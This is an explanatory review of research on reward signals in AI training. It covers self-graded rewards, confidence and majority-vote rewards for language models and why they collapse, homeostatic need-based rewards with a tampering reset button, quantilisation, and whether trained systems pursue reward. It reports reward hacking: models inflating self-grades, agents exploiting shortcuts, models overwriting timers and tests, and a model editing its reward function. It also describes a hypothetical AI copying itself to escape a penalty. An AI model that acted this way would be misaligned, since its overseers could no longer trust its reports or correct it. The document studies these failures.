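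"Accuracy" on summaries is a ROUGE score, which measures how much wording a summary shares with a reference summary. A good summary in different words scores poorly, so some of the 0.55 may come from the measure rather than from overconfidence. Comparing the conditions is more informative because both use the same measure. If accuracy in the honest condition was close to the control's 0.20, about 0.15 of the extra inflation came from worse summaries and the rest from higher grades.

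Africa and Ting suggest that ambiguous tasks encourage inflation because honest work has a lower expected reward, so a guaranteed 1 offers a larger gain. But inflation also occurred on clear tasks. On arithmetic, Mistral inflated its grades while still getting about 75% of the answers right, whereas Llama mostly abandoned the task. The experiment used small models on three simple tasks, and larger models might not inflate their grades, or might do so more subtly. Still, it shows that models can easily find the shortcut in the lemma within a few hundred rounds of ordinary training.

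### What confidence and voting gain at first

Rewards based on confidence or voting work much better at first, and a model can't earn them just by writing down a number. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 competition mathematics problems. For each problem, the model wrote seven responses, and the algorithm compared each response's reward with the group's average. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH500) and programming (LiveCodeBench). The training did not include programming.

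| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 |
| Correct answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 |
| Majority vote | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 |

Majority voting did almost as well as an answer key. Self-certainty did slightly worse on mathematics but much better on programming. Zhao and colleagues attribute the programming result to the reward covering the whole response, which encouraged the model to reason at length before writing code.

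The model rewarded for self-certainty made its gains in math early. After ten training steps, it scored 81.1% on GSM8K and 61.8% on MATH500, both above its final scores.

In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for such rapid progress. They trained three Qwen models on self-certainty and both kinds of entropy, and examined one model's answers to 496 test questions. Before training, 291 answers were correct, but 31 of those were in the wrong format and would not have counted. After 20 steps, 289 were correct, and only one of those was in the wrong format. The model's score rose from 260 to 288, although it was no better at mathematics.

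The same explanation probably accounts for much of the largest improvement Zhao and colleagues report. Their smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, went from 9% to 53% on MATH500, but it initially answered chat prompts with repetitive nonsense.

Shafayat and colleagues found larger gains that are harder to explain by format alone. They used majority votes to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which already specialised in mathematics, and roughly doubled its average accuracy on three competition tests it hadn't trained on. On two of the three training sets, its peak performance matched that of a model trained on correct answers. On the hardest set, DAPO, it reached about 75% of that model's final performance.

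### How the gains disappear

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, performance generally declined after about step 20 and eventually fell below its starting level. By step 40, the model they examined gave 261 correct answers. (Their text says 235, but their breakdown lists that as the number of wrong answers.) Words such as "but", "wait" and "because" became rarer as training continued. The researchers suggest that the model at first hesitated too much to finish its answers and later became too confident to reconsider them.

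Majority voting took longer to fail. On DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, just as the reward jumped. The model had learned to write almost random text followed by the same final answer to every question. This maximizes the reward, because identical answers make every vote unanimous.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, tested whether better settings could prevent the decline. They tuned five confidence and voting rewards separately on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and all five rose and then fell. Even with the most stable settings they found, training collapsed at around 1,000 steps.

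Step counts are hard to compare because each experiment used a different number of problems per step. Zhang and colleagues' 20 steps covered about 2,600 problems, and Shafayat and colleagues' 400 to 600 steps covered between 6,400 and 9,600. He and colleagues' 1,000 steps were four passes through about 17,000 problems. Collapse can therefore come much later with a suitable model, reward and settings, and short experiments can end before it happens. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that under long training, self-certainty failed on every model, and majority voting failed on all but one, which specialised in mathematics. On that model, self-certainty collapsed after about 200 steps.

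These rewards fail in different ways. Multiplying token probabilities favours short responses. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a ten-token response scores 0.35 and a twenty-token response scores 0.12. He et al. found that this reward led to answers that were far too short. Averaging over tokens removes that advantage, but the entropy rewards led to repetition because repeated text is easy to predict. Performance declined more gradually with self-certainty and majority voting.

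The damage can also extend beyond mathematics. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that models that collapsed under confidence or entropy rewards also did worse on programming and general knowledge, while the scores of models that collapsed under voting hardly changed on those tasks. The paper suggests that voting corrupts mainly the final answer and leaves most of the reasoning intact, whereas confidence rewards concentrate probability on a small set of tokens throughout the response.

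### Sharpening what the model already believes

He and colleagues argue that all these rewards work by sharpening, which means making the model's most probable answers more probable still. For majority voting, let p be the probability of the winning answer, and let β be the strength of the penalty for moving away from the current model. If training fully optimised the reward from one vote, the new probability would be

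p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β = 1, an answer's probability rises from 40% to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. A real training step produces only part of each increase, but He and colleagues prove that the probability approaches 100% if the winner never changes and every step makes it more likely. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) reaches the same conclusion.

The formula does not refer to the correct answer. If the 40% answer is right, three rounds turn a mediocre model into an excellent one. If it is wrong, and the right answer started at 35%, the right answer falls to about 4%. Sharpening therefore helps only on questions where the model's most likely answer is already correct, even if the model gives that answer less than half the time.

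He et al. trained a model on one problem at a time, using an entropy reward. In 22 of 25 cases, the model became more confident in its original answer, right or wrong. It switched from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong once.

If sharpening is the mechanism, models whose confidence is a better guide to correctness should collapse later. He et al. measured how many steps of majority-vote training it took before less than 1% of a model's rewards agreed with the correct answers. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B reached that point by step 40. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse also gained more from training on correct answers. The time a model takes to collapse can therefore serve as a quick test of whether that training is worthwhile, and the test needs no answer key.

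Zhang and colleagues emphasise uncertainty instead. They found that models with high initial entropy gained most, while instruction-tuned models, which start out more certain, gained little. When they blended the parameters of a base model and an instruction-tuned one, blends with up to 15% of the instruction-tuned model still improved, but one with 20% hardly did. He and colleagues object that high entropy can't explain why this training succeeds, since base models start with more of it and yet collapse sooner. The two findings are compatible, because a very uncertain model has more room to sharpen, but how long sharpening remains useful depends on whether its most likely answers are right.

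### Why wrong votes can still teach

Sharpening one problem at a time can't explain all the evidence. He et al. trained a model on 32 problems for which almost every majority vote was wrong, and its scores on other competition problems still improved. They suggest that training on so few problems makes only local changes to the model, and that sharpening can still help on unseen problems where the model is confident in the right answer.

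Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, propose a different account, in which a wrong vote does little harm unless other wrong votes push in the same direction. Each training step adds up the adjustments computed from many problems and applies the total to one shared set of parameters. With 64 to 128 problems per step, a problem's own adjustment accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem.

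In each of the five models tested, the cosine between the adjustments from majority votes and those from correct answers was 1, within the margin of error, after a correction for the random choice of problems. A cosine of 1 means the two adjustments point in the same direction, 0 means their directions are unrelated and −1 means they are opposite.

They then reversed 20% of the correct rewards at random, and the cosine stayed at about 1. When they instead chose the 20% by response length, taking the reward from the longest correct responses and giving it to the shortest incorrect ones, the cosine fell to 0.29. At 31%, it was slightly negative. A reward can be wrong quite often and still train a model well if its mistakes have no common pattern.

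This also suggests why confidence is a riskier reward than a vote. A confidence reward favours confident responses to every question, which is a common pattern. The cosine for length-adjusted self-certainty was 0.97 on a small Qwen model but only 0.76 to 0.79 on instruction-tuned Llama models. A model that gives the same final answer to every question would be an extreme case of shared error, though Wilson and colleagues did not study models after collapse.

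Their training results partly support the sharpening account. After 20 steps, training on majority votes raised single-answer accuracy on MATH-500 by 23.7 percentage points, almost as much as the 26.2 points from training on correct answers. But when the most common of 64 answers counted, training on votes added only 2.6 points, compared with 9.9 from training on correct answers. Training on votes mostly taught the model to produce in one attempt the answer it would previously have reached by voting.

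Training did correct some wrong answers, however. Of the 134 hardest test problems, none of which the model had trained on, 66 had a wrong majority answer before training. Afterwards, 13 of those 66 had a correct one, about three times as many as expected by chance. The experiment covers only one model and the first 20 steps, and errors from successive steps accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would. It shows why voting works early, but not whether the errors continue to cancel out.

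### What delays collapse

The easiest precaution is to stop training before accuracy falls. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of the DAPO problems, with correct answers, and stopped training when accuracy on them peaked. Accuracy on the other tests peaked at nearly the same step, so about 170 labelled problems were enough to preserve most of the gain. The developer still needs some correct answers, but far fewer than training on them would require.

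Training on easier problems also helps. Shafayat and colleagues trained a model only on the third of DAPO where its votes agreed most, a subset that can be chosen without an answer key. The model improved through three full passes without collapsing and performed about as well as one trained on the whole set with correct answers. This fits the sharpening account, since agreement tends to be highest where the model is already right.

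Training on a small set of problems can be safer than training on a large one. In experiments by He and colleagues, performance remained stable over 600 training steps with up to 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that on a small set, the model soon gives the same answer to a question every time, so no response scores above the average and training has nothing left to reinforce. On a large set, they suggest, the model keeps encountering questions on which its votes are divided, and giving the same answer to every question becomes the easiest way to make the votes agree. Developers can therefore use these rewards fairly safely to adapt a model to a short list of questions it is about to answer, but this doesn't give them a way to keep improving it.

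Experiments have had conflicting results on whether to freeze the grader. Zhao and colleagues measured self-certainty with a fixed copy of the original model, and around step 100 the policy learned to raise its score by adding an already solved problem to the end of its answer. Accuracy collapsed, whereas training remained stable throughout the experiment when the grader changed along with the policy. For voting, Shafayat and colleagues found that training was more stable and performed about as well when they took all the votes from the original model before training began.

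The difference probably comes from what they froze. Votes taken in advance form an answer key with some mistakes in it, and the policy can score on a question only by giving the recorded answer. A frozen confidence measure assigns a score to any text the policy can write, so the policy can search for text that the measure overrates, as it can with a learned reward model. But Wilson and colleagues found that fixed votes from the original model were nearly as accurate as fresh ones yet produced much less of the adjustment that correct answers would have.

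### Separating the grade from the reward

The most direct remedy is Africa and Ting's honest condition, in which the model still grades itself and a developer can read the grades, but they don't affect the reward. This removed the inflation on arithmetic and film reviews, but not on summaries. It also requires a reward from another source, which the developer lacked in the first place.

For some tasks, a program can easily check the model's answer. One example, from He and colleagues, is integration, where finding a formula is hard but checking it numerically at a few points is easy. Programs can also run code against tests and check formal proofs. Whether an answer passes such a check is an ordinary outcome feature, and a proof checker doesn't become less reliable as the model improves.

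The same researchers also tried an intermediate arrangement, in which the model checks a definite fact about its own answer. The model had to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The researchers then prompted it to judge whether its expression was correct and used its verdict as the reward. Around step 200, the verdicts became less accurate as the policy began to exploit mistakes in the checking. They then recovered, and true performance rose throughout. This self-check reward worked much better than an entropy reward.

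Learning also depended on how well the model could follow instructions. The base version of Qwen3-1.7B learned with only one of two checking prompts, while the instruction-tuned version learned with both and improved from just over 60% to more than 80%. He and colleagues call this an external reward because arithmetic has an objective answer. But the model still grades its own answers, so the grade isn't independent of the model, even if easy checking makes it more reliable. Africa and Ting's models inflated their grades even on single-digit arithmetic after training that reinforced the grade along with the answer.

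Separating the grade from the reward removes only the direct incentive to inflate the grade. Africa and Ting warn that a more capable model might realise that its self-assessments affect whether people trust it, deploy it or use its outputs as future training data. It could then inflate its grades to influence those outcomes.

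## Is a satisfaction signal safe if it can be filled up?

A model that grades its own work can always gain from a higher grade until it reaches the top of the scale. A need, by contrast, shrinks as the system satisfies it. A cleaning robot whose need for cleanliness is at zero has no reason to scrub the same floor all night or stockpile bleach. Some researchers therefore hope that an AI system with needs it can satisfy would have no reason to go to extremes.

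In *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, the independent researcher Roland Pihlakas (2025) argues for giving AI systems goals that can be fully met. An AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible can always use more steel, but one whose goal is to make 100 can stop at 100. Pihlakas models such goals on homeostasis, the process by which an organism keeps conditions such as its temperature and water level within a healthy range. Too much food is bad for an animal, as is too little, so a homeostatic goal penalises both. It also has to be one goal among several. If the penalty for each need is the square of its distance from its target, being four units short of water gives a penalty of 16, while being one unit short of each of four needs gives a total of only 4. The agent can't make up for thirst by eating twice as much, and it turns to whichever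 need is furthest from its target. Pihlakas also expects an agent whose needs are met to accept new instructions more readily, because it has little left to protect.

### From hunger to a reward formula

*Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021) traces the idea to the psychologist Clark Hull, who proposed in 1943 that animals act to reduce their drives, and to an early attempt by George Konidaris and Andrew Barto to build such drives into a learning algorithm. Keramati and Gutkin then worked out the mathematics in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (2014). They treat the state of an animal's body as a point in a space whose dimensions are quantities such as temperature and blood glucose. The drive is the distance from that point to the ideal state, and the reward for an outcome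 is how much it reduces the drive.

They prove that an animal that maximises the discounted sum of these rewards also minimises the discounted sum of its deviations from the ideal state. The discount is essential, because without it the total reward depends only on the drive at the start and the end. Suppose two robots start a shift with a drive of 0.75 and end it with a drive of zero. The first reduces its drive to zero at once. The second lets its drive jump to 3 and reduces it to zero 100 steps later. Without a discount, both earn 0.75. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the first still earns 0.75, but the second earns −2.25 + 3 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about −1.15.

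The theory also describes how such a system can go wrong. An animal must estimate how much a food will relieve its hunger before digesting it, and Keramati and Gutkin suggest it does so by taste. If the estimate is too high, the animal is rewarded for more relief than it gets. They use this to explain why animals overeat very tasty food.

### Why the total is capped

Metoyer tested a version with three needs: to see new views, to pick up objects and to open doors. Each need is a number between 0 and 1 and starts at 0.5. The drive D and the reward are

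D(h) = h₁² + h₂² + h₃²

reward = D(hₜ) − D(hₜ₊₁)

The starting drive is therefore 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. Picking up a key takes the second need from 0.5 to 0, which gives a reward of 0.25. A new view lowers the first need by only 0.1, which gives a reward of 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09. All three needs also grow a little at every step, and this growth counts as negative reward.

Over an episode of T steps, the rewards add up to

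(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_T₋₁ − D_T) = D₀ − D_T

The rewards form a telescoping sum, in which every drive value except the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so cancels. Since the drive can't fall below zero, an episode's total reward can't exceed the starting drive of 0.75, and discounting can't raise that limit. The agent can drop the key and pick it up again, but the need has to grow in between, and that growth subtracts as much reward as the extra relief adds.

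The cap disappears if the designer rewards relieving a need without penalizing its growth. A need that comes back every hour could earn a new reward every hour indefinitely. Metoyer also tried a fixed bonus for each event, with no limit on how often the agent could collect it. All 20 agents trained on this bonus learned to repeat the event. They picked up objects about 297 times per episode and collected a total reward of 77, roughly a hundred times the cap on the need-based reward.

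### A button that relieves every need

Metoyer's main experiment used DoorKey, a small grid puzzle in which an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The reward for reaching the goal is almost 1 if the agent is quick and about 0.1 if it arrives at the last moment. One of the agent's seven actions normally does nothing, but Metoyer made it set all three needs to zero. An agent that used this action on the first step would get the whole 0.75 without moving, by tampering with the inputs to the reward rather than its formula.

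Each agent trained for two million steps with PPO, the standard training algorithm. A run counted as solved if the agent succeeded in at least 90% of episodes during the last tenth of training. Across four settings, agents with the reset action solved the puzzle in 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 for agents with the same needs and random seeds but no reset action. In a second puzzle, KeyCorridor, an agent has to find a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball. Agents solved it in 0 of 20 runs with the reset and 20 of 20 without it.

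### Failing was not the best policy

In these experiments, cheating by abandoning the task was not the best policy, as it would be if the agent could freely choose its own grade. An episode in which the agent fails the puzzle brings no task reward, so its total reward can't exceed 0.75. Metoyer compared this with the rewards for solving 200 layouts of each puzzle. In DoorKey, the median shortest solution took 17 steps, which gives a task reward of about 0.98. At the growth rates used in the reset experiments, a plan that reset the needs once or twice and also solved the puzzle always earned at least 1.46. The trained agents averaged about 0.7.

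An ideal planner would therefore press the button and still go to the goal. On a simplified grid, Metoyer calculated that access to the reset button raised the best possible return by only 0.012 or 0.048, depending on how fast the needs grew.

Metoyer compared the layouts after the experiments had finished. The timing matters little, because anyone can repeat the calculation. But the calculation assumes an agent that can see the whole grid, and the trained agents saw only a seven-by-seven patch. The restricted view probably didn't cause their failure, since agents with the same view did well when they had no reset.

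### What the agents learned

The agents with the reset still acted almost at random, so the evidence doesn't show that they learned to press the button and ignore the door. Policy entropy, which measures how evenly an agent spreads its choices, has a maximum of 1.95 with seven actions. The four groups with the reset finished with median entropies between 1.84 and 1.94, compared with 0.07 to 1.14 for the matching groups without it.

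An agent that chose at random would press the button on about 14% of steps. The trained agents pressed it on only 6% to 10% of steps when needs grew slowly, and on 19% to 27% when needs grew faster. They had adjusted how often they pressed, but they hadn't learned much else. They picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only about one in six. Few agents learned the task and then abandoned it. Of the 77 runs in which an agent reached the goal at some point but failed in the end, only 7 showed a substantial rise in success followed by a decline.

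Metoyer suggests that random behaviour already earned enough reward to remove most of the pressure to improve. A random agent presses the button about 91 times in a full episode, which should keep its needs low and earn it most of the 0.75. The trained agents, which were nearly random, earned 93% to 96% of the cap. The goal offered more reward, but they rarely reached it, while the button rewarded them immediately. PPO may have made this worse through advantage normalisation, which rescales the learning signals in each small batch of experience to a standard spread. Frequent small rewards can then set the scale for a rare large one.

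Metoyer didn't test this explanation. Turning normalisation off doesn't show whether it's correct either, because without normalisation, agents that received only the task reward never learned DoorKey.

### Worse than no signal

The clearest comparison comes from DoorKey with normalisation on and slowly growing needs. The last column shows the success rate averaged over all of training, so it also reflects how quickly the agents learned.

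| Reward | Runs solved, of 20 | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 11 | 44% |
| Task and needs, no reset | 20 | 90% |
| Task and needs, free reset | 1 | 4% |
| Task and needs, reset costs 0.01 | 3 | 15% |
| Task and needs, reset costs 0.1 | 20 | 60% |
| Task and needs, reset costs 1 | 20 | 82% |

The needs helped the agent a great deal when it had to open doors to relieve them, but once it could relieve them directly, it would have been better off without them.

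Metoyer had chosen needs that corresponded to steps in the solution, such as picking up the key, and much of the help came simply from rewarding those steps. A control that rewarded each step once per episode also solved all 20 runs in an earlier round. Agents whose needs never returned after being satisfied learned about as fast as agents whose needs did.

Penalizing the reset worked much better than Metoyer had predicted. The prediction was that only about 3 of 20 runs would be solved with a penalty of 0.1. Simple arithmetic may explain the jump between 0.01 and 0.1. If an agent presses the button once every seven steps, with a discount of 0.99, its total discounted penalty is about 14 times the penalty for one press. At 0.01 the total is 0.14, which leaves most of the 0.75. At 0.1 it is 1.43, so random pressing loses more reward than it gains, and the agent has to find a better strategy.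 This fits Metoyer's explanation but doesn't prove it.

Penalizing the shortcut is less useful as a general remedy than these results suggest. The designer has to know that the shortcut exists and detect every use of it, and a designer who can do that can often remove the shortcut instead. The penalty also has to be harder to tamper with than the needs were.

### Collecting the same relief twice

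Even without a reset, the cap didn't always stop agents from repeating a rewarded event. In DoorKey with normalisation on, some agents learned to keep picking up and dropping the key until time ran out. None did so when needs grew slowly, but 9 of 20 did when needs grew by 1/40 per step, and 18 of 20 did at 1/30.

This strategy worked very badly. When the needs grew even faster, agents that used it finished with a total need reward of between −1.54 and −1.27 per episode. They kept the need to pick things up fairly low while the other two needs rose almost to their maximum. By contrast, the agents that repeated an event for a fixed bonus earned more with every repetition.

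Metoyer first suspected that agents fell into the loop before they discovered the goal. But starting them in the same room as the goal early in training made no difference, and 10 of 20 still ended up in the loop. The loop vanished when Metoyer turned normalisation off, and in KeyCorridor it appeared early and then faded. So it is a less general problem than the reset, which ruined performance in both puzzles.

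### How much weight the experiments can bear

Metoyer's paper is a single-author preprint covering two small puzzles and one learning algorithm, with almost the same settings throughout. Metoyer didn't vary how strongly PPO encourages random behaviour, which is an obvious gap when the main finding is that agents stayed random. The reset was also available at every step. A real system's need meter might be much harder to reach, and random behaviour would then be less likely to reach it.

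Metoyer wrote down predictions before each of the later rounds and published a digital fingerprint of each file, which lets a reader check that the file hasn't changed since. No outside service recorded when the files were made, so readers have to trust Metoyer about the timing. Of 23 hypotheses, 9 were not supported, including several about why agents behave as they do. Metoyer reports this openly, and it is a good reason to trust the paper's explanations less than its counts. The difference between 2 and 71 solved runs out of 80 is far too large to be luck. Checking it should also take little computing, since all the experiments ran on one desktop-class processor in about 16 hours.

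Other evidence also suggests that standard learning algorithms have trouble learning when to stop. *From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) tests this in a set of grid worlds, on the theory that bounded goals weaken the incentive for extreme actions. In one world, an agent simply collects food. DQN, a common form of Q-learning with neural networks, did as well there as a program of handwritten rules, scoring 19.9. In another, the agent also loses points for being too hungry or too full. The handwritten rules scored 8.2, but every learning algorithm scored about −91 after a million steps of training, about the same as an agent acting at random.

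These agents had no reset action to distract them. The handwritten rules show that the task was possible, so the low scores again reflect what the algorithms learned. However, it isn't clear from the scores whether the agents starved or overate. Results were somewhat better on a fixed map (up to −73), which suggests that part of the difficulty was finding the food.

A related problem in language models shows that specifying a limit doesn't guarantee that a system will respect it. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) gave models long, simple tasks such as keeping a quantity near a target. The models showed that they understood the goal and often behaved well for many steps, but then they began to ignore the target and push the quantity ever higher, or to pursue one goal at the expense of the rest.

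### Outcome rewards can have a cap too

The case for needs mixes two choices that a designer can make separately. One is whether the reward describes outcomes or the system's own state. The other is whether the total has a limit. The cleaning robot could have any of these rewards:

| | No limit | A limit |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome features | One point for every tile it ever cleans | One point per clean tile, up to 60 per shift |
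| Satisfaction signal | A payment each time a need is relieved | Relief of a need minus its growth, or a self-grade from 0 to 1 |

Capping the tile count stops a robot from cleaning forever without giving it any needs. Metoyer's experiments included capped rewards. The task reward could never exceed 1, and the control that rewarded each event only once capped the rewards for the key and the door. That control did as well as the needs did without a reset, and it had no need meter to empty. It did keep a record of which events it had already rewarded, but the experiments gave the agent no way to erase it.

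A cap limits how much an agent can gain by tampering, which helps if the real task is worth more. If a designer knows that tampering can never be worth more than 0.75, they can make honest success worth 1, and an ideal planner then won't give up the task to tamper. The designer still has to check the margin, because the agent's needs keep growing while it works. At Metoyer's fastest growth rate, the shortest solution to DoorKey was worth no more than 0.75 on 35 of 200 layouts. Another route, on which the agent dropped the key once and picked it up again, restored the margin on all of them.

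Self-grading has a cap but no margin, because honest work can't earn more than the 1 that a dishonest model gives itself.

### Why a modest goal can still lead to extreme plans

A cap limits how much reward an agent can get, but it doesn't limit how much effort the agent will put into securing that reward. Suppose an AI receives a reward of 1 if a bin contains exactly 100 paperclips and 0 otherwise. It has a 99% chance of success if it leaves the bin alone and a 99.9999% chance if it builds a fortress around it. A planner that maximises expected reward builds the fortress. The agent Michael Cohen described behaves the same way, guarding its maximum reward against ever smaller risks.

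One response is to penalize effort, so that such a small gain isn't worth pursuing. A commenter on Pihlakas's essay replies that an AI made lazy this way could rent a server, copy its own code and delete the laziness. The copy would build the fortress, with almost no effort from the original. The commenter compares this to a person who can't concentrate and takes a stimulant to get through the work.

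Pihlakas accepts that something like this could happen, and describes homeostasis as necessary for a safe system but not sufficient. But he disputes that making the copy would have no downside for the original AI, which he argues should have many goals and count any harm that its copy does to them. He also points out that whoever ordered the paperclips probably wants to take them away, so an AI that understood the request wouldn't guard them forever. Both replies are sensible, but hard for a designer to implement. The AI will count the harm done by a fortress only if the fortress damages something on its list of goals, and incomplete lists were the original problem with rewarding outcomes.

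### Satisficing and quantilisation

Another way to avoid extremes is to keep the reward the same and change how the agent uses it. A satisficer, to use the economist Herbert Simon's term, accepts the first plan that is good enough. If its threshold is a 95% chance of 100 paperclips, it can leave the bin alone. But building the fortress also meets that threshold, so the agent may do that instead, depending on the order in which it considers its plans.

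Quantilisation, the compromise that picks at random from the best few percent of ordinary plans, gives a firmer guarantee. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed it in a paper that the institute announced in *New paper* (2015). The motivating example is an agent rewarded for making money on the stock market, with no penalty for causing a crash. A maximiser will cause a crash if that is the most profitable plan. A quantiliser might start from the distribution of trades that human investors make and choose at random from the top fraction q.

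No plan can then become more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the original distribution. If one ordinary plan in 10,000 would cause a crash, and q is 5%, the chance that the agent picks such a plan is at most 20 in 10,000, or 0.2%. The guarantee weakens as q shrinks, because the agent behaves more like a maximiser. It also weakens with repetition, since a 0.2% risk on each of 1,000 independent choices gives an 86% chance of at least one crash.

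Neither satisficing nor quantilising depends on whether the reward describes outcomes or satisfaction, and neither fixes a bad signal. In DoorKey with a free reset, a satisficer with a threshold of 0.7 would accept almost random behaviour. With a threshold of 1, it would have to solve the puzzle, because no failing episode can score that high. A quantiliser's results would similarly depend on q if it started from random behaviour. Suppose random behaviour reaches the goal in 2% of episodes, and those episodes score highest. With q at 1%, every plan the quantiliser might choose would solve the puzzle, but with q at 10%, four in five would fail.

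## Do trained systems pursue the outcome or the reward?

Knowing which behaviour gets the most reward doesn't tell a designer what a trained system will do. Metoyer's agents would have got the most reward by solving the puzzle and pressing the reset button, but most of them acted almost at random. It is even harder to tell from the reward what a system is pursuing, since a robot that cleans an office perfectly might be pursuing either clean floors or the points it gets for them.

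Alex Turner argued in 2022 that researchers too readily assume a system trained with rewards will want the reward. He calls a system a reward optimiser if it earns a lot of reward and also reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. He didn't expect ordinary reinforcement learning to produce one.

### Why reward might not become the goal

Turner's argument starts from what a training algorithm does when a reward arrives. When someone out for pizza with friends takes a bite and enjoys it, the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the bite, such as "the pizza shop is nearby" and "it'll be fun to see my friends". These thoughts are about pizza and friends. The thought "this will activate my reward circuitry" would grow stronger only if the person were already thinking it.

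Turner applies the same reasoning to a robot whose trainer presses a reward button each time the robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever was active in the robot's network at the time, mostly the machinery for recognising and carrying rubbish. The robot may later work out that the button causes the reward, but it has no habit of acting to get the button pressed, so he sees no reason for it to seize the button.

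A simple calculation supports part of this. Suppose the robot presses the button with probability p and otherwise does its task. For a policy with one adjustable parameter, the average push that training gives towards pressing is

p · (1 − p) · (R_button − R_task)

If the button gives a reward of 100, the task gives 1, and the chance of pressing the button on each attempt, p, is 50%, the push toward pressing is about 25. If p is one in a million, the push is about 0.0001, and a batch of 1,000 attempts has only a 0.1% chance of containing a press. A huge reward has no effect on a policy that never tries the action that earns it. One press could have a large effect, though, and Turner advises keeping the button away from the robot until it can foresee what pressing would do.

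By then, Turner argued, the robot would probably leave the button alone. A robot that wants rubbish in bins can predict that pressing the button would make it want to press the button, and that it would then leave the rubbish where it is. He thinks people avoid wireheading for much the same reason. Someone who cares about their dog doesn't want to become a person who cares only about an electric current in their brain.

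Some learning algorithms provably converge on the policy with the highest return, but only under conditions that don't hold in the real world, such as enough exploration to discover every source of reward. A robot that explored that thoroughly would soon destroy itself. The proofs therefore don't guarantee that a real trained system will optimise reward. Turner points out that if they applied to people, the existence of a sufficiently pleasant drug on the other side of the world would force everyone to travel there and take it.

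Training selects for high reward, and others argue that it must therefore produce systems whose goal is reward. Turner replies that evolution selected for reproductive success, yet people don't make that their goal. Selecting for reward also selects for anything that always accompanies it, such as white surfaces in the office with grey dirt and white tiles.

Turner limits his argument to methods such as PPO, which adjust a policy directly. He accepts that AIXI, the ideal agent that Ring and Orseau based theirs on, would wirehead, but he doubts that real training leads towards anything like it. He also concedes that people care about reward to some extent, and thinks most would choose the pleasure of eating pizza over a pizza that gave them no pleasure. So he expects trained systems to have some desire for reward, as a secondary motive.

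If he is right, designers should choose a reward by asking which habits it will strengthen, not whether it would be safe to maximise. A robot trained to satisfy a need for cleanliness that only mopping can relieve might end up liking mopping and not caring about the need.

### What language models already know

One of Turner's arguments was that reward could become a system's main goal only if the system started pursuing it early in training, before other goals took hold. But a system that has only just begun to learn doesn't know what reward is. Similarly, people come to value their friends long before they hear about the brain's reward circuitry.

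In 2025 he withdrew this argument because it doesn't fit language models. Before reinforcement learning starts, a language model has already been trained on textbooks about reinforcement learning and discussions of AI systems that cheat. It can therefore think about reward from the first step of reinforcement learning, and if such a thought precedes a high score, training can strengthen it. Turner adds that a model may have absorbed the stereotype that clever AIs always want reward and may come to apply it to itself. He also thinks a developer could easily make a language model prioritise reward deliberately, perhaps just by telling it to.

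He still predicts that ordinary training alone won't turn a model into a reward optimiser, and he has said what would prove him wrong. Across varied tasks, the model would have to choose a higher reward signal over completing the task in more than 70% of cases where it couldn't have both. It would also have to try to influence the signal, for example by deceiving whoever assigns it.

Turner distinguishes specification gaming from reward optimisation. A model games its specification when it is asked to write a function and instead writes code that returns the expected answer to each test. A reward optimiser would pursue the reward number itself, and might overwrite its reward function so that it always returned the largest possible value. Turner thinks that nearly everything observed so far is specification gaming, and that the many readers who thought language models had already refuted him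 by cheating on their tasks have confused the two.

He also doesn't accept a model's written reasoning as proof. A model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may be using "reward" as shorthand for doing well, or imitating how AIs talk in its training text. It may also be pursuing reward, either as a means to something else or for its own sake.

Critics of the restatement think the distinction is less reassuring than it sounds. One of them suggests that models such as o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025, do want to "solve the task". They sometimes do strange things to achieve this that training never rewarded. Their idea of solving the task can also include tampering with the tests, which makes it closer to what the grader rewards than to what the user meant. This critic doesn't believe o3 would short-circuit its own reward if it could. But a much more capable model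 that wanted to solve the task by any means would be dangerous for much the same reasons as a reward optimiser.

The boundary is also hard to draw in practice. Another critic cites a model that had to make a function run as fast as possible and instead overwrote the timer to always return zero. Turner's categories leave it unclear whether the timer is part of the task or the reward. If the timer is an input to the reward function, as a camera is, Everitt and colleagues would call overwriting it input tampering.

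The best-known early test of tampering is *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), by Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic. They tried to lead a version of Anthropic's Claude model step by step from milder forms of gaming to editing its own reward function. By Turner's count, it took the last step in only 8 of 33,000 trials, or about 0.02%, even though the reward function was plainly broken. He takes this as support for his prediction. The result shows that gaming need not lead to frequent tampering. It is weaker evidence about what the model wanted, because a model can want a high score without thinking of editing the program that calculates it. The models of 2024 were also less aware of their own training than later models.

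### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Pursuing the outcome and pursuing the reward normally produce the same behaviour, so a direct test has to separate the two motives. Researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, separated them by changing what a model believed its grader wanted (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). The model is reward-seeking if its behaviour follows that belief even when its users or developers want the opposite.

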